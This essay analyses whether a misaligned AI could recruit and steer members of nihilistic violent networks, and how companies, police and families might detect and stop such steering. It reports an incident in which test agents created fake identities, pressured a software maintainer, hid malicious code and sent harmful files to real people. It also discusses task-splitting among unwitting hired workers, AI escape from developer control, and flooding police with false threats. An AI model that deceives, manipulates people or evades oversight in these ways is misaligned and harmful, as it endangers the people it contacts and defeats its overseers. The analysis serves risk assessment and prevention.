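In July 2026 an AI agent pressured a real person without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

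In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files and messages to other people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One person was suspicious of a file and opened it only in an isolated environment.

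The fake identities are the most relevant detail here because a single voice cannot easily replace the influence of a group, but an AI can pretend to be several people who all want the same thing. According to AISI, the deception was a by-product of the agent trying to complete its task. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought they were part of the exercise. In some runs, errors in the instructions had made the task look impossible, which may have encouraged extreme methods, but agents also broke the rules when the instructions were adequate.

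The agent failed even though it was seeking only an approval, which is far less to ask of a maintainer than an act of violence. But the maintainer was a difficult target, because checking strangers' code is part of his work and he had no personal tie to the people urging him on. A lonely teenager who had spent months talking to the same invented friends would have less reason to doubt them. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on somebody being alert.

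## Could a misaligned AI steer people who want destruction?

The fear that a misaligned AI could use 764 or similar networks rests on several separate claims, and some have much better support than others. For the fear to come true, six things would have to hold:

- The AI would gain something from human helpers.
- It could find people who want destruction and reach them.
- It could influence them without a cause to appeal to.
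- They would do what it asked, and not just some harm of their own choosing.
- What they did would serve its aims.
- Nobody would expose the plan first.

Carlsmith (2021) took the same approach to a larger question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, setting out the case for concern in six premises and assessing them. An argument that needs all its premises to be true can be no more probable than its least likely premise.

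### Why an AI might want human helpers

Several writers on AI safety expect a hostile AI to look for human help. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a company that develops the first AI able to do any remote job as well as a person. He estimates that the company could run several hundred million copies for a year. People could still switch off the servers, so hostile copies would need property of their own. He suggests they could use manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later to get people to rent it for them. On paper, a person would hold the property, which would make the arrangement hard for the authorities to notice.

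Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, and compare this to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. They also think that an AI far more intelligent than people might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. In an earlier example of Yudkowsky's, quoted in *One does not simply replace the humans*, someone does laboratory work with "no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-level abilities).

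None of these scenarios depends on people who want destruction. The AI's helpers are tenants and laboratory assistants, and Karnofsky adds political leaders and company executives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a more ordinary route, in which AI assistants manipulate their users and take over more and more of their decisions, until the AIs effectively control large companies.

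Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more doubtful. He and two colleagues examined whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. He concludes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that this would be very hard, though not impossible. He agrees that the AI would need human help, but counts this as an obstacle. It would have to persuade people to help, hide what it was doing for long enough, and then keep operating after society had collapsed and nobody was left to support it.

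The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could order a tiny part of the population to make weapons, "possibly for a bogus reason", and would not need to hurry. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how the AI would gain control.

The first premise is therefore fairly strong for an AI that still depends on people for physical work, though it would need them less as robots improved. But Vermeer and the writers he disagrees with mostly discuss human helpers in general, and it takes further argument to conclude that an AI would turn to a teenager in the Com.

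### Finding and reaching them

An AI agent could in principle do much of what a human recruiter does. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) describes systems that would look for vulnerable people, contact them through invented personas and draw them into private groups. Yeo writes about extremists who use AI, but a misaligned AI acting for itself would have to take the same steps.

Yeo's example of a human recruiter is Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State who built a following on Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016 with an informal, personal style. Few people can do this well, and each has time for only so many conversations, a limit an AI would not have.

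Yeo thinks that AI is already persuasive enough but cannot yet make credible first contact, which requires an agent to create and run fake accounts by itself. That may no longer be much of an obstacle. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, an agent invented several identities and used them to approach strangers, though it did not achieve its goal. Yeo also writes that there is no evidence so far of organised efforts to radicalise people with chatbots. This conflicts with FBI director Kash Patel's unsupported claim that nihilistic networks were already releasing chatbots.

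Public channels would be easier for an AI to enter than the inner circles, where members demand proof of a crime and may watch a newcomer for months. An AI that wrote to everyone it could find would also reach victims, curious onlookers, researchers and undercover police officers. Michail Chkhikvishvili of the Maniac Murder Cult spent months coaching an undercover FBI employee, and an AI could make the same mistake many times.

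A misaligned model inside a popular chatbot might not have to look for people with violent interests, because some would come to it. It would not need a fake account or an introduction to talk to them. But it could not choose who came, and its developer could read what it wrote to them.

### Influence without a cause

People with no fixed doctrine may be easier to redirect than believers. An Islamic State sympathiser might refuse an order that he thought his religion forbade. Members of 764 have no comparable rules, and the group rarely discourages violence against anyone, so an AI would not need to learn a doctrine or explain why the target had changed. The change in some groups' entry requirements suggests that members also accept a new kind of task once their group rewards it.

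The lack of a doctrine would become a disadvantage if the AI needed the same people for a long time. Someone who will hurt a stranger for approval may leave as soon as another group offers more, whereas a believer's cause can keep him committed through months of boredom or silence. The AI would have to keep giving a 764 member attention, and each reward might have to be larger than the last.

The AI would also have to supply an audience, because clout depends on peers and praise from one unknown account is worth little. It could join a real group, but rivals there might expose it or give the recruit a different task. It could instead invent a whole group. A lonely teenager might believe in such a group for a long time, especially since new splinter groups appear so often that an unfamiliar name would not be suspicious. But his standing in it would mean nothing to anyone else in the Com, and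 he might discover this the first time he boasted to them.

A manipulative AI might be able to steer people through affection, without offering them doctrine or status. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a less flattering model, many users demanded its return. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-4o had not been trying to win supporters, and ask what an AI that did try could achieve. The episode is good evidence that people can become loyal to a chatbot without sharing a cause with it. But complaining to a company takes almost no effort or risk, so the episode is weak evidence that they would commit crimes for one. These users also wanted to keep a companion, whereas most 764 members seem to want recognition from other people.

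In the known cases of political violence, chatbots have mostly strengthened beliefs that people already held. Singapore detained two teenagers in 2024 after they had talked extensively with chatbots and pledged allegiance to Islamic State, but Yeo does not think the chatbots were the main source of their radicalisation. Someone without a cause has fewer beliefs for a chatbot to strengthen, though it could still strengthen their contempt for people or their wish to be famous.

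On balance, the third premise is plausible for a single act that a person is already close to committing, but much less plausible for anything that requires months of loyalty.

### Getting the right act

Most people who talk about violence never commit any. Varga cites research showing that the vast majority of people with radical views do not act on them, and thinks resistance from friends and family is part of the reason. A chatbot that always agrees may weaken that resistance, but nobody knows by how much. When human directors get someone to act, the result often differs from what they ordered. In Helsinki, for example, hired gunmen shot at the wrong family's flat.

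It is also much easier to encourage a crime than to choose which crime someone commits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains how little encouragement English law requires to hold someone responsible for another person's crime. In *R v Giannetto*, the court said it would be enough to answer "oh goody" when a man announced that he was going to kill his wife. By that standard, the chatbot that told Jaswant Singh Chail his plan to kill the Queen was "very wise" would probably have been guilty if it had been a person. But in both examples the other man had already chosen the victim, so neither shows the kind of control a misaligned AI would need to bring about a particular act.

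The fifth premise, that the act would serve the AI's aims, is probably the weakest. A stabbing in a Swedish suburb would not get an AI a server or stop its developer from switching it off. It might hurt the AI by leading the police to the accounts behind it. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time and to avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, as people planning a revolution usually do. If he is right, an AI with long-term plans would have good reason to avoid working with teenagers who film their crimes.

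The tasks that he and others have in mind also call for different people. Renting a building requires a bank account and identity documents, laboratory work requires training, and both require someone reliable and discreet. A 17-year-old who keeps incriminating videos would be a poor choice for either.

For most goals, a misaligned AI's alliance with people who want collapse would eventually break down, because the AI would need power stations and networks to keep running. But an AI might want violence as a distraction while it did something else, or want a rival's equipment destroyed. An AI whose only goal was to cause harm would accept any kind of harm.

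The sixth premise, that nobody would expose the plan before it was carried out, is much more plausible for a single attack than for a long plan with many recruits. A recruit who believed he was talking to another teenager could not tell the police that it was an AI, but his phone would still hold the messages.

### Paid workers, believers and other AIs

An AI that needs people to do things for it can hire some of them openly. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, was built so that AI agents could pay people to do tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. About a third had been posted through channels built for software rather than through the ordinary web page. People can use those channels too, so this does not establish that AI agents posted the tasks by themselves. But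 one account posted 20 tasks, typically less than half a minute apart, which suggests automation. The median price was $25 per worker.

Workers could not reliably tell who was employing them, since the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks. They could also see a task without knowing its purpose. Seven advertisements from one automated service asked people to phone a public library and report the answers to a computer. Another advertisement asked someone to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person, and a worker could not have known whether that person had a reason to hide.

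Not all of this shows an AI acting independently. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a delivery in Barcelona as an agent acting in the physical world without any apparent human review. Krook quotes what seems to be the advertisement for that delivery, in which the agent asked somebody to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi. David had to be at the door to receive it, so he probably knew about the arrangement.

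Krook argues that an AI could divide a crime among such workers so that none of them knew what they were part of, much as the leader in a heist film tells each specialist only his own job. A worker who did not know would probably not be guilty, because his liability depends on what he knew. Krook's argument does not measure how often this would work. The method could work only for crimes whose parts look innocent, which rules out stabbing a stranger, and a person who notices that a job is criminal may refuse it or call the police.

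For an AI, the one advantage of people who want destruction over ordinary workers is therefore their willingness to do obvious harm. Other people will do such harm too, since Nordic gangs have found teenagers who will shoot someone for money.

Some people who might knowingly help a hostile AI have no interest in destruction. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) criticises "AI collaborationists". Its main example is the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said in a talk called *AI succession* that AIs would displace people and that "it behooves us to give them every advantage". The quoted remarks don't support violence or helping an AI deceive its developer, and the paper also applies the label to specialists who automate other people's jobs for money, so not everyone it covers is a potential ally of a hostile AI. Still, a person who sincerely thought that AI should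 replace humanity would have a more lasting reason to help than a boy who wanted clout. Someone like that who worked in the AI industry might also have access to computers that no member of 764 could offer.

Other AI agents might be more useful than any of these people for computer work. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

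| Possible helper | Reason to help | What they offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who wants destruction | Status or a wish for collapse | Willingness to do obvious harm | Unreliable and likely to boast |
| Believer in AI succession | Conviction | Perhaps skill or access | Might reject deception or violence |
| Unwitting paid worker | Money | Ordinary physical tasks | May refuse or report a visible crime |
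| Deluded follower | Devotion to a persona | Perhaps close obedience | Rare and unpredictable |
| Other AI agent | Shared goal or instructions | Speed, numbers and technical skill | Cannot do physical work without equipment |

If the family's allegations in the Gavalas case are accurate, a deluded follower may come closest to following an AI's instructions exactly. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly went armed to the building Gemini had named, even though he had no group to impress. But an AI could not count on finding such a person, or on him staying well enough to carry out a plan.

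### A staged estimate

The premises allow a rough calculation. Suppose an AI contacts 10,000 people in and around these networks. Some reply, some of those stay in contact, and some of those commit an act. Some of the acts are both useful to the AI and unnoticed until they are complete. The rates below are invented to show how these stages combine.

| Stage | Starting guess | All four rates halved | All four rates doubled |
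|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reply | 10%, or 1,000 people | 5%, or 500 | 20%, or 2,000 |
| Stay in contact | 10%, or 100 people | 5%, or 25 | 20%, or 400 |
| Act | 5%, or 5 people | 2.5%, or 0.6 | 10%, or 40 |
| Useful and unnoticed | 20%, or 1 act | 10%, or 0.06 | 40%, or 16 |

The starting guess gives one useful act. Halving every rate gives one-sixteenth of an act, so the AI would have to repeat the whole effort about 16 times to expect one success. Doubling every rate gives 16 acts. Nobody could confidently reject any of the three columns, so the calculation cannot show whether the danger is negligible or serious.

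Nobody has measured any of the four rates for an AI approaching people in these networks. The closest figure for the first stage comes from RentAHuman, where Mehta and Deshkumar report that 5.3% of views led to an application. They also give a higher total for applications, which would make the rate about 9%. Their figures for places filled also conflict, but employers most plausibly filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. These numbers describe people looking for legal paid work, who have little in common with someone who gets a message about violence from a stranger.

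For the second stage, chat logs show that a few people talk to a chatbot for months, but not what share of those who start will continue. The persuasion experiments measured changes of opinion among volunteers, not whether people stayed in contact or acted. No researcher could ethically test the third stage. The likelihood of the fourth depends on the AI's goal, and would be far higher if any disorder served that goal than if it required a specific act, such as opening a particular door.

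An AI could try to make up for low rates by contacting more people. If all four rates were halved, it would need to reach 160,000 people to expect one useful act. The FBI estimates that the whole Com has only thousands of members, so the AI would run out of suitable people long before that and have to turn to a wider public less inclined to violence.

The rates could also change together. An AI that learned from each refusal might improve all of them. But if one recruit realised what he was talking to and posted the conversation, people in every group that saw it might stop replying.

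### Scattered harm and a dependable force

The same invented figures show why an AI could cause violence without being able to organise it. Suppose 100 people stay in contact and each independently has a 5% chance of acting. The chance that at least one of them acts is over 99%, and the chance that at least three do is about 88%. But if a plan needs three particular people to act, the chance that all three do is 5% × 5% × 5%, or one in 8,000. Even if each had a 50% chance, the plan would fail seven times out of eight, and more often if some of them acted on the wrong day or against the wrong target.

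An AI could keep several people in reserve for each part of a plan, as a careful human planner might, but in these groups each extra person is another who might film it or brag about it. The people most likely to act are also not necessarily the most likely to follow instructions. The boy behind the Hässelby stabbing had already attacked someone before, which made him dangerous but does not show that anyone could have sent him to a particular address at a particular time.

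An AI could therefore plausibly cause scattered harm, because it would need only a few receptive people and almost any act would do. To build a dependable force, it would need the same people to stay loyal, follow instructions accurately and keep quiet for months, and the known cases give little reason to expect all three. Even a failed attempt could leave several people stabbed by recruits who misunderstood the AI, grew impatient or wanted to be the first to attack.

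## Where steering could be noticed and stopped

An isolated attack needs few people and little planning, so preventing one usually means noticing a single person in time. If that person has been confiding in a chatbot, the company that runs it may have the first chance to notice.

### The account OpenAI closed

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 its 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school, and then herself. Police said she had also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

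OpenAI does not dispute that it banned the account without a referral. Its vice president of global policy wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" its rule then required for one (O'Leary, 2026). After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

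The parties dispute what happened inside OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that 41 lawsuits, brought by victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district, are before a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected such a recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If this is true, OpenAI detected the danger and its leaders decided not to act on it. O'Leary's letter shows that reviewers considered a police referral in 2025, so OpenAI had a way to make one, although Varga blames the lack of any mechanism for passing such warnings to the authorities.

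In November 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that it has no psychotherapist's duty to protect third parties. It also said that the attacker's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three after October 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These figures cover a period well after the June ban, so they must at least partly describe the second account. They are a reasonable defence against the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen this particular attack, but they also show why a rule that requires a named target can miss an attacker.

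Outsiders cannot yet judge the reviewers' decision, because OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed. OpenAI says releasing the history could harm the police investigation. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 17 December the judge will hear a request from the publisher of The Wall Street Journal to open the court records.

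### How the referral rule changed

OpenAI still refers people to the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, but it now interprets this more broadly. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have begun loosening the rule before the attack. If so, checking old bans against the new criteria might have led OpenAI to refer this account to the police in time.

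OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. The number therefore cannot show whether the new rule catches more dangerous people. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include.

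By comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter. US law requires companies to report child abuse material they find, and software can match known images automatically, whereas someone assessing a violent conversation has to guess what the user will do next.

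### What wider referral would cost

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who says that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one. With very many users, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one in a million will commit a serious attack within a year. That makes 500 attackers. Suppose also that software flags half of them and one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 250 future attackers and about 500,000 other people, and human reviewers then decide whom to report:

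| Reviewers' rule | Attackers referred | Others referred | Referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 40% of flagged attackers, 0.1% of flagged others | 100 | 500 | 6 |
| Wider: 80% of flagged attackers, 2% of flagged others | 200 | 10,000 | 51 |
| Refer everyone flagged | 250 | 500,000 | About 2,000 |

Moving from the strict rule to the wider one would alert the police to another 100 attackers, but they would also have to look into 9,500 more people. All these rates are invented. The strict rule happens to produce about 150 referrals a quarter, close to OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI's reviewers could be much more or less accurate than this.

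Some people in the third column might be suicidal or threatening a partner, so not all of them would be false alarms. Anyone whose attack the police prevented would also later be counted in that column, which makes referral look less useful than it is.

How much harm a mistake does depends on what the police do. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, and the man spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his side of the conversation. This objection is serious because nobody can tell who introduced an idea without seeing the chatbot's replies.

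Wider monitoring could also discourage people from telling a chatbot about thoughts they want help with. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted by TechCentral.ie, warns that biased software might flag minority groups more often. The opinion article *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) argues that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but that the public cannot tell whether the system works if the threshold for reporting is private. Canada's Bill C-34, still before Parliament in the autumn of 2026, would make companies publish safety plans. It would also require crisis protocols for conversations about violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

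The case for wider action is strongest for steps short of calling the police. Dukić and colleagues recommend referral routes for people who are not an imminent danger. OpenAI already notifies parents when a linked teenager's account breaks its rules on violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A mistaken message to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken arrest, so a company can justify sending more messages. But these messages reach only families who have linked their accounts, and a parent may not know what to do next.

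### Removing pages and arresting members

In June and July 2026, investigators from nine countries collected about 4,340 web addresses with nihilistic extremist content and referred them to online platforms, according to Europol (2026). One address may lead to a single video, so the figure is not a count of websites or groups. A referral is a request to review material, and the platform decides whether to remove it. Europol did not report how many pages were removed, although MCAC's *Europol shuts down thousands of websites linked to global nihilist network* (2026) says Europol took the websites down. Europol also announced no arrests from the action.

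Removing public pages probably helps most with newcomers. Europol says recommendation algorithms show Com material to young people who never searched for it. Removal has less effect on private chats, where much of the coercion happens, and members who keep archives can upload the material again.

Arrests remove particular offenders, but so far in small numbers. Europol began Project Compass in January 2025 with police from 28 countries. In the first year, police arrested 30 people, linked 179 others to the Com and partially identified 62 victims, according to eSecurity Planet's *Europol Operation Targets Online Network Exploiting Minors*. Apostol's *The Com* reports that police safeguarded four victims.

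764 outlasted its founder's arrest and its split in 2022. In *Is "nihilistic violent extremism" actually violent extremism?*, terrorism researcher Leena Malkki describes the summer action as one of many against the Com over four or five years. This history shows that groups re-form, but not whether it usually takes them days or months. Europol could find out by checking the same addresses a month later and searching for copies elsewhere.

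Even a brief interruption could matter to someone being steered. If a platform closes the chat where a boy expects to livestream an attack, he loses his audience and perhaps his contact with the person urging him on. But the group may move somewhere with less moderation and take him with it.

### Child protection, exit work and treatment

Relatives, teachers and doctors can notice changes that police monitoring misses. The Week reports that attackers usually have no criminal record and often communicate in encrypted groups. A University of Helsinki brief (RADIA, 2025) offers advice on recognising the signs and finding support. It calls these groups "violence-focused online communities" instead of using the term NVE. Teachers will probably find the brief's term easier to use, because they can see that a pupil is obsessed with violence without knowing what he thinks of society.

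Varga proposes that threat assessment teams routinely ask which AI platforms a person uses, how often and what they talk about. Asking would take almost no effort and could reveal an attachment to a chatbot persona that a search of the person's social media would miss. But it only works if the person answers honestly and someone is already worried enough to ask.

Leaving 764 differs from leaving a movement with a firm doctrine. A mentor might win every argument about Satanism, but the teenager could still have no friends, or the group could still hold a recording of his crime. Programs that help members leave would have to deal with the blackmail and give him somewhere else to belong. Many members are both victims and offenders, so they also need a way to ask for help without assuming that the first conversation will lead to criminal charges. Treatment matters more for members who are delusional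 or suicidal than for those who enjoy the status.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled evaluation of exit work or treatment for people leaving these networks. Such a study would be difficult because serious violence is rare even among people who worry the authorities. If 1% of them would commit a serious attack without help and a programme halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. Britain's Channel panels adopted 1,810 cases in the year to September 2025, so the study would need every case for more than five years, and half of those people would receive no help.

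A smaller study could measure whether people cut contact with a group, stop hurting themselves or return to school. These outcomes matter in themselves, especially for children, but they would not show that a programme prevents killings.

### Does a terrorist label help?

Clifford argues that a terrorist label gives 764 members prestige, which would explain why he has seen them brag about being ranked with Islamic State. But members who boast about everything would boast about the label even if it gave them no prestige. Comparing recruitment before and after Canada listed 764 as a terrorist group in December 2025 would be a better test, although arrests and publicity in the same period would make the result harder to interpret.

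The case for designation is mostly practical. Designation gives US prosecutors more charges to choose from, and it can justify more police time, let the authorities act against people who fund or assist a group, and give platforms a clear reason to remove its propaganda. It works best against a group with a stable name and membership, but an offshoot of 764 can change its name within hours.

A girl who was threatened into recruiting others may be less willing to contact the police if she thinks they will treat her as a terrorist. A government could make this less likely by publicly explaining how it treats people who were coerced.

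Refusing to designate the groups would not remove the prestige, because the FBI already calls 764 a top priority and the press repeats it. Officials may be able to limit that prestige more by how they describe offenders, for example by calling them people who abuse children and leaving out their ranks and screen names.

### Chatbots that calm a conversation

In ISD's test of ten chatbots, only Claude consistently de-escalated conversations while recognising wider signs of radicalisation. Dukić and colleagues conclude that chatbots might help with prevention, for instance by directing someone to support or helping staff decide who needs attention first. They want people to supervise any such use and independent researchers to evaluate it.

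However, the study did not measure whether users changed, and an angry teenager might ignore a calm reply or switch to a chatbot that agrees with him. The earlier finding that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months is somewhat encouraging, but those volunteers had agreed to a discussion, and a member of 764 who wants status may have no false belief to correct.

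Using a chatbot to calm dangerous users also conflicts with the usual response, which is to ban them. Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. This would stop the chatbot from feeding the fixation, but could also cut off someone who was still willing to listen. After a ban, the company may lose track of the user, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge case. Passing the user to a trained person before ending the conversation would avoid some of these problems, if enough trained people were available.

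### If the AI itself were hostile

Most of these safeguards are designed for cases where the user is the danger and the chatbot is harmless or careless. OpenAI, for example, says that its detection systems analyse users' content and behaviour. To catch a hostile model in its own product, a company would also need to check the model's replies for attempts to steer people, preferably with a separate system that the model could not influence.

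Varga notes that in the recent attacks where AI's part was detected, the platform's own systems detected it. If an AI escaped and ran on servers outside its developer's control, the company would lose that warning, with no logs to read and no account to close.

| Measure | Hostile AI inside a company's chatbot | Hostile AI outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Company review of chats | Useful if it covers the AI's replies | Unavailable |
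| Training the AI to calm users | Cannot be relied on | Cannot be relied on |
| Messaging platforms removing accounts | Little use, since users come to it | Slows the AI until it opens new accounts |
| Relatives, teachers and doctors | Still useful | Still useful |
| Arrests and terrorism charges | Stop recruits, not the AI | Stop recruits, not the AI |
| Security at the target | Still useful | Still useful |

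Measures that watch the recruit or protect the target hold up best when an AI is doing the steering, because they don't depend on knowing who is sending the messages. A mother who sees that her son has stopped sleeping and started filming himself with knives can act without knowing whether his new friend is a person. Controls on weapons don't depend on knowing this either. People in these networks tend to boast, so a recruit might also reveal what he is doing to friends the AI had never contacted.

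An AI could try to weaken these defences by teaching a recruit to hide things from his family or persuading him that they were against him. It could also pose as thousands of users making convincing threats, overwhelming the police with false alarms while a real recruit prepared. A lower threshold for referring users to the police would make this easier unless companies first checked that a real person was behind each account.

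Police could use a recruit's phone to trace the accounts that contacted him, and perhaps the payments and servers behind them. A hosting company could then switch off those servers. This would work only if the AI had no copies elsewhere and if investigators realised they were looking for a machine. If they did not realise this, they might spend months searching for a teenager instead.
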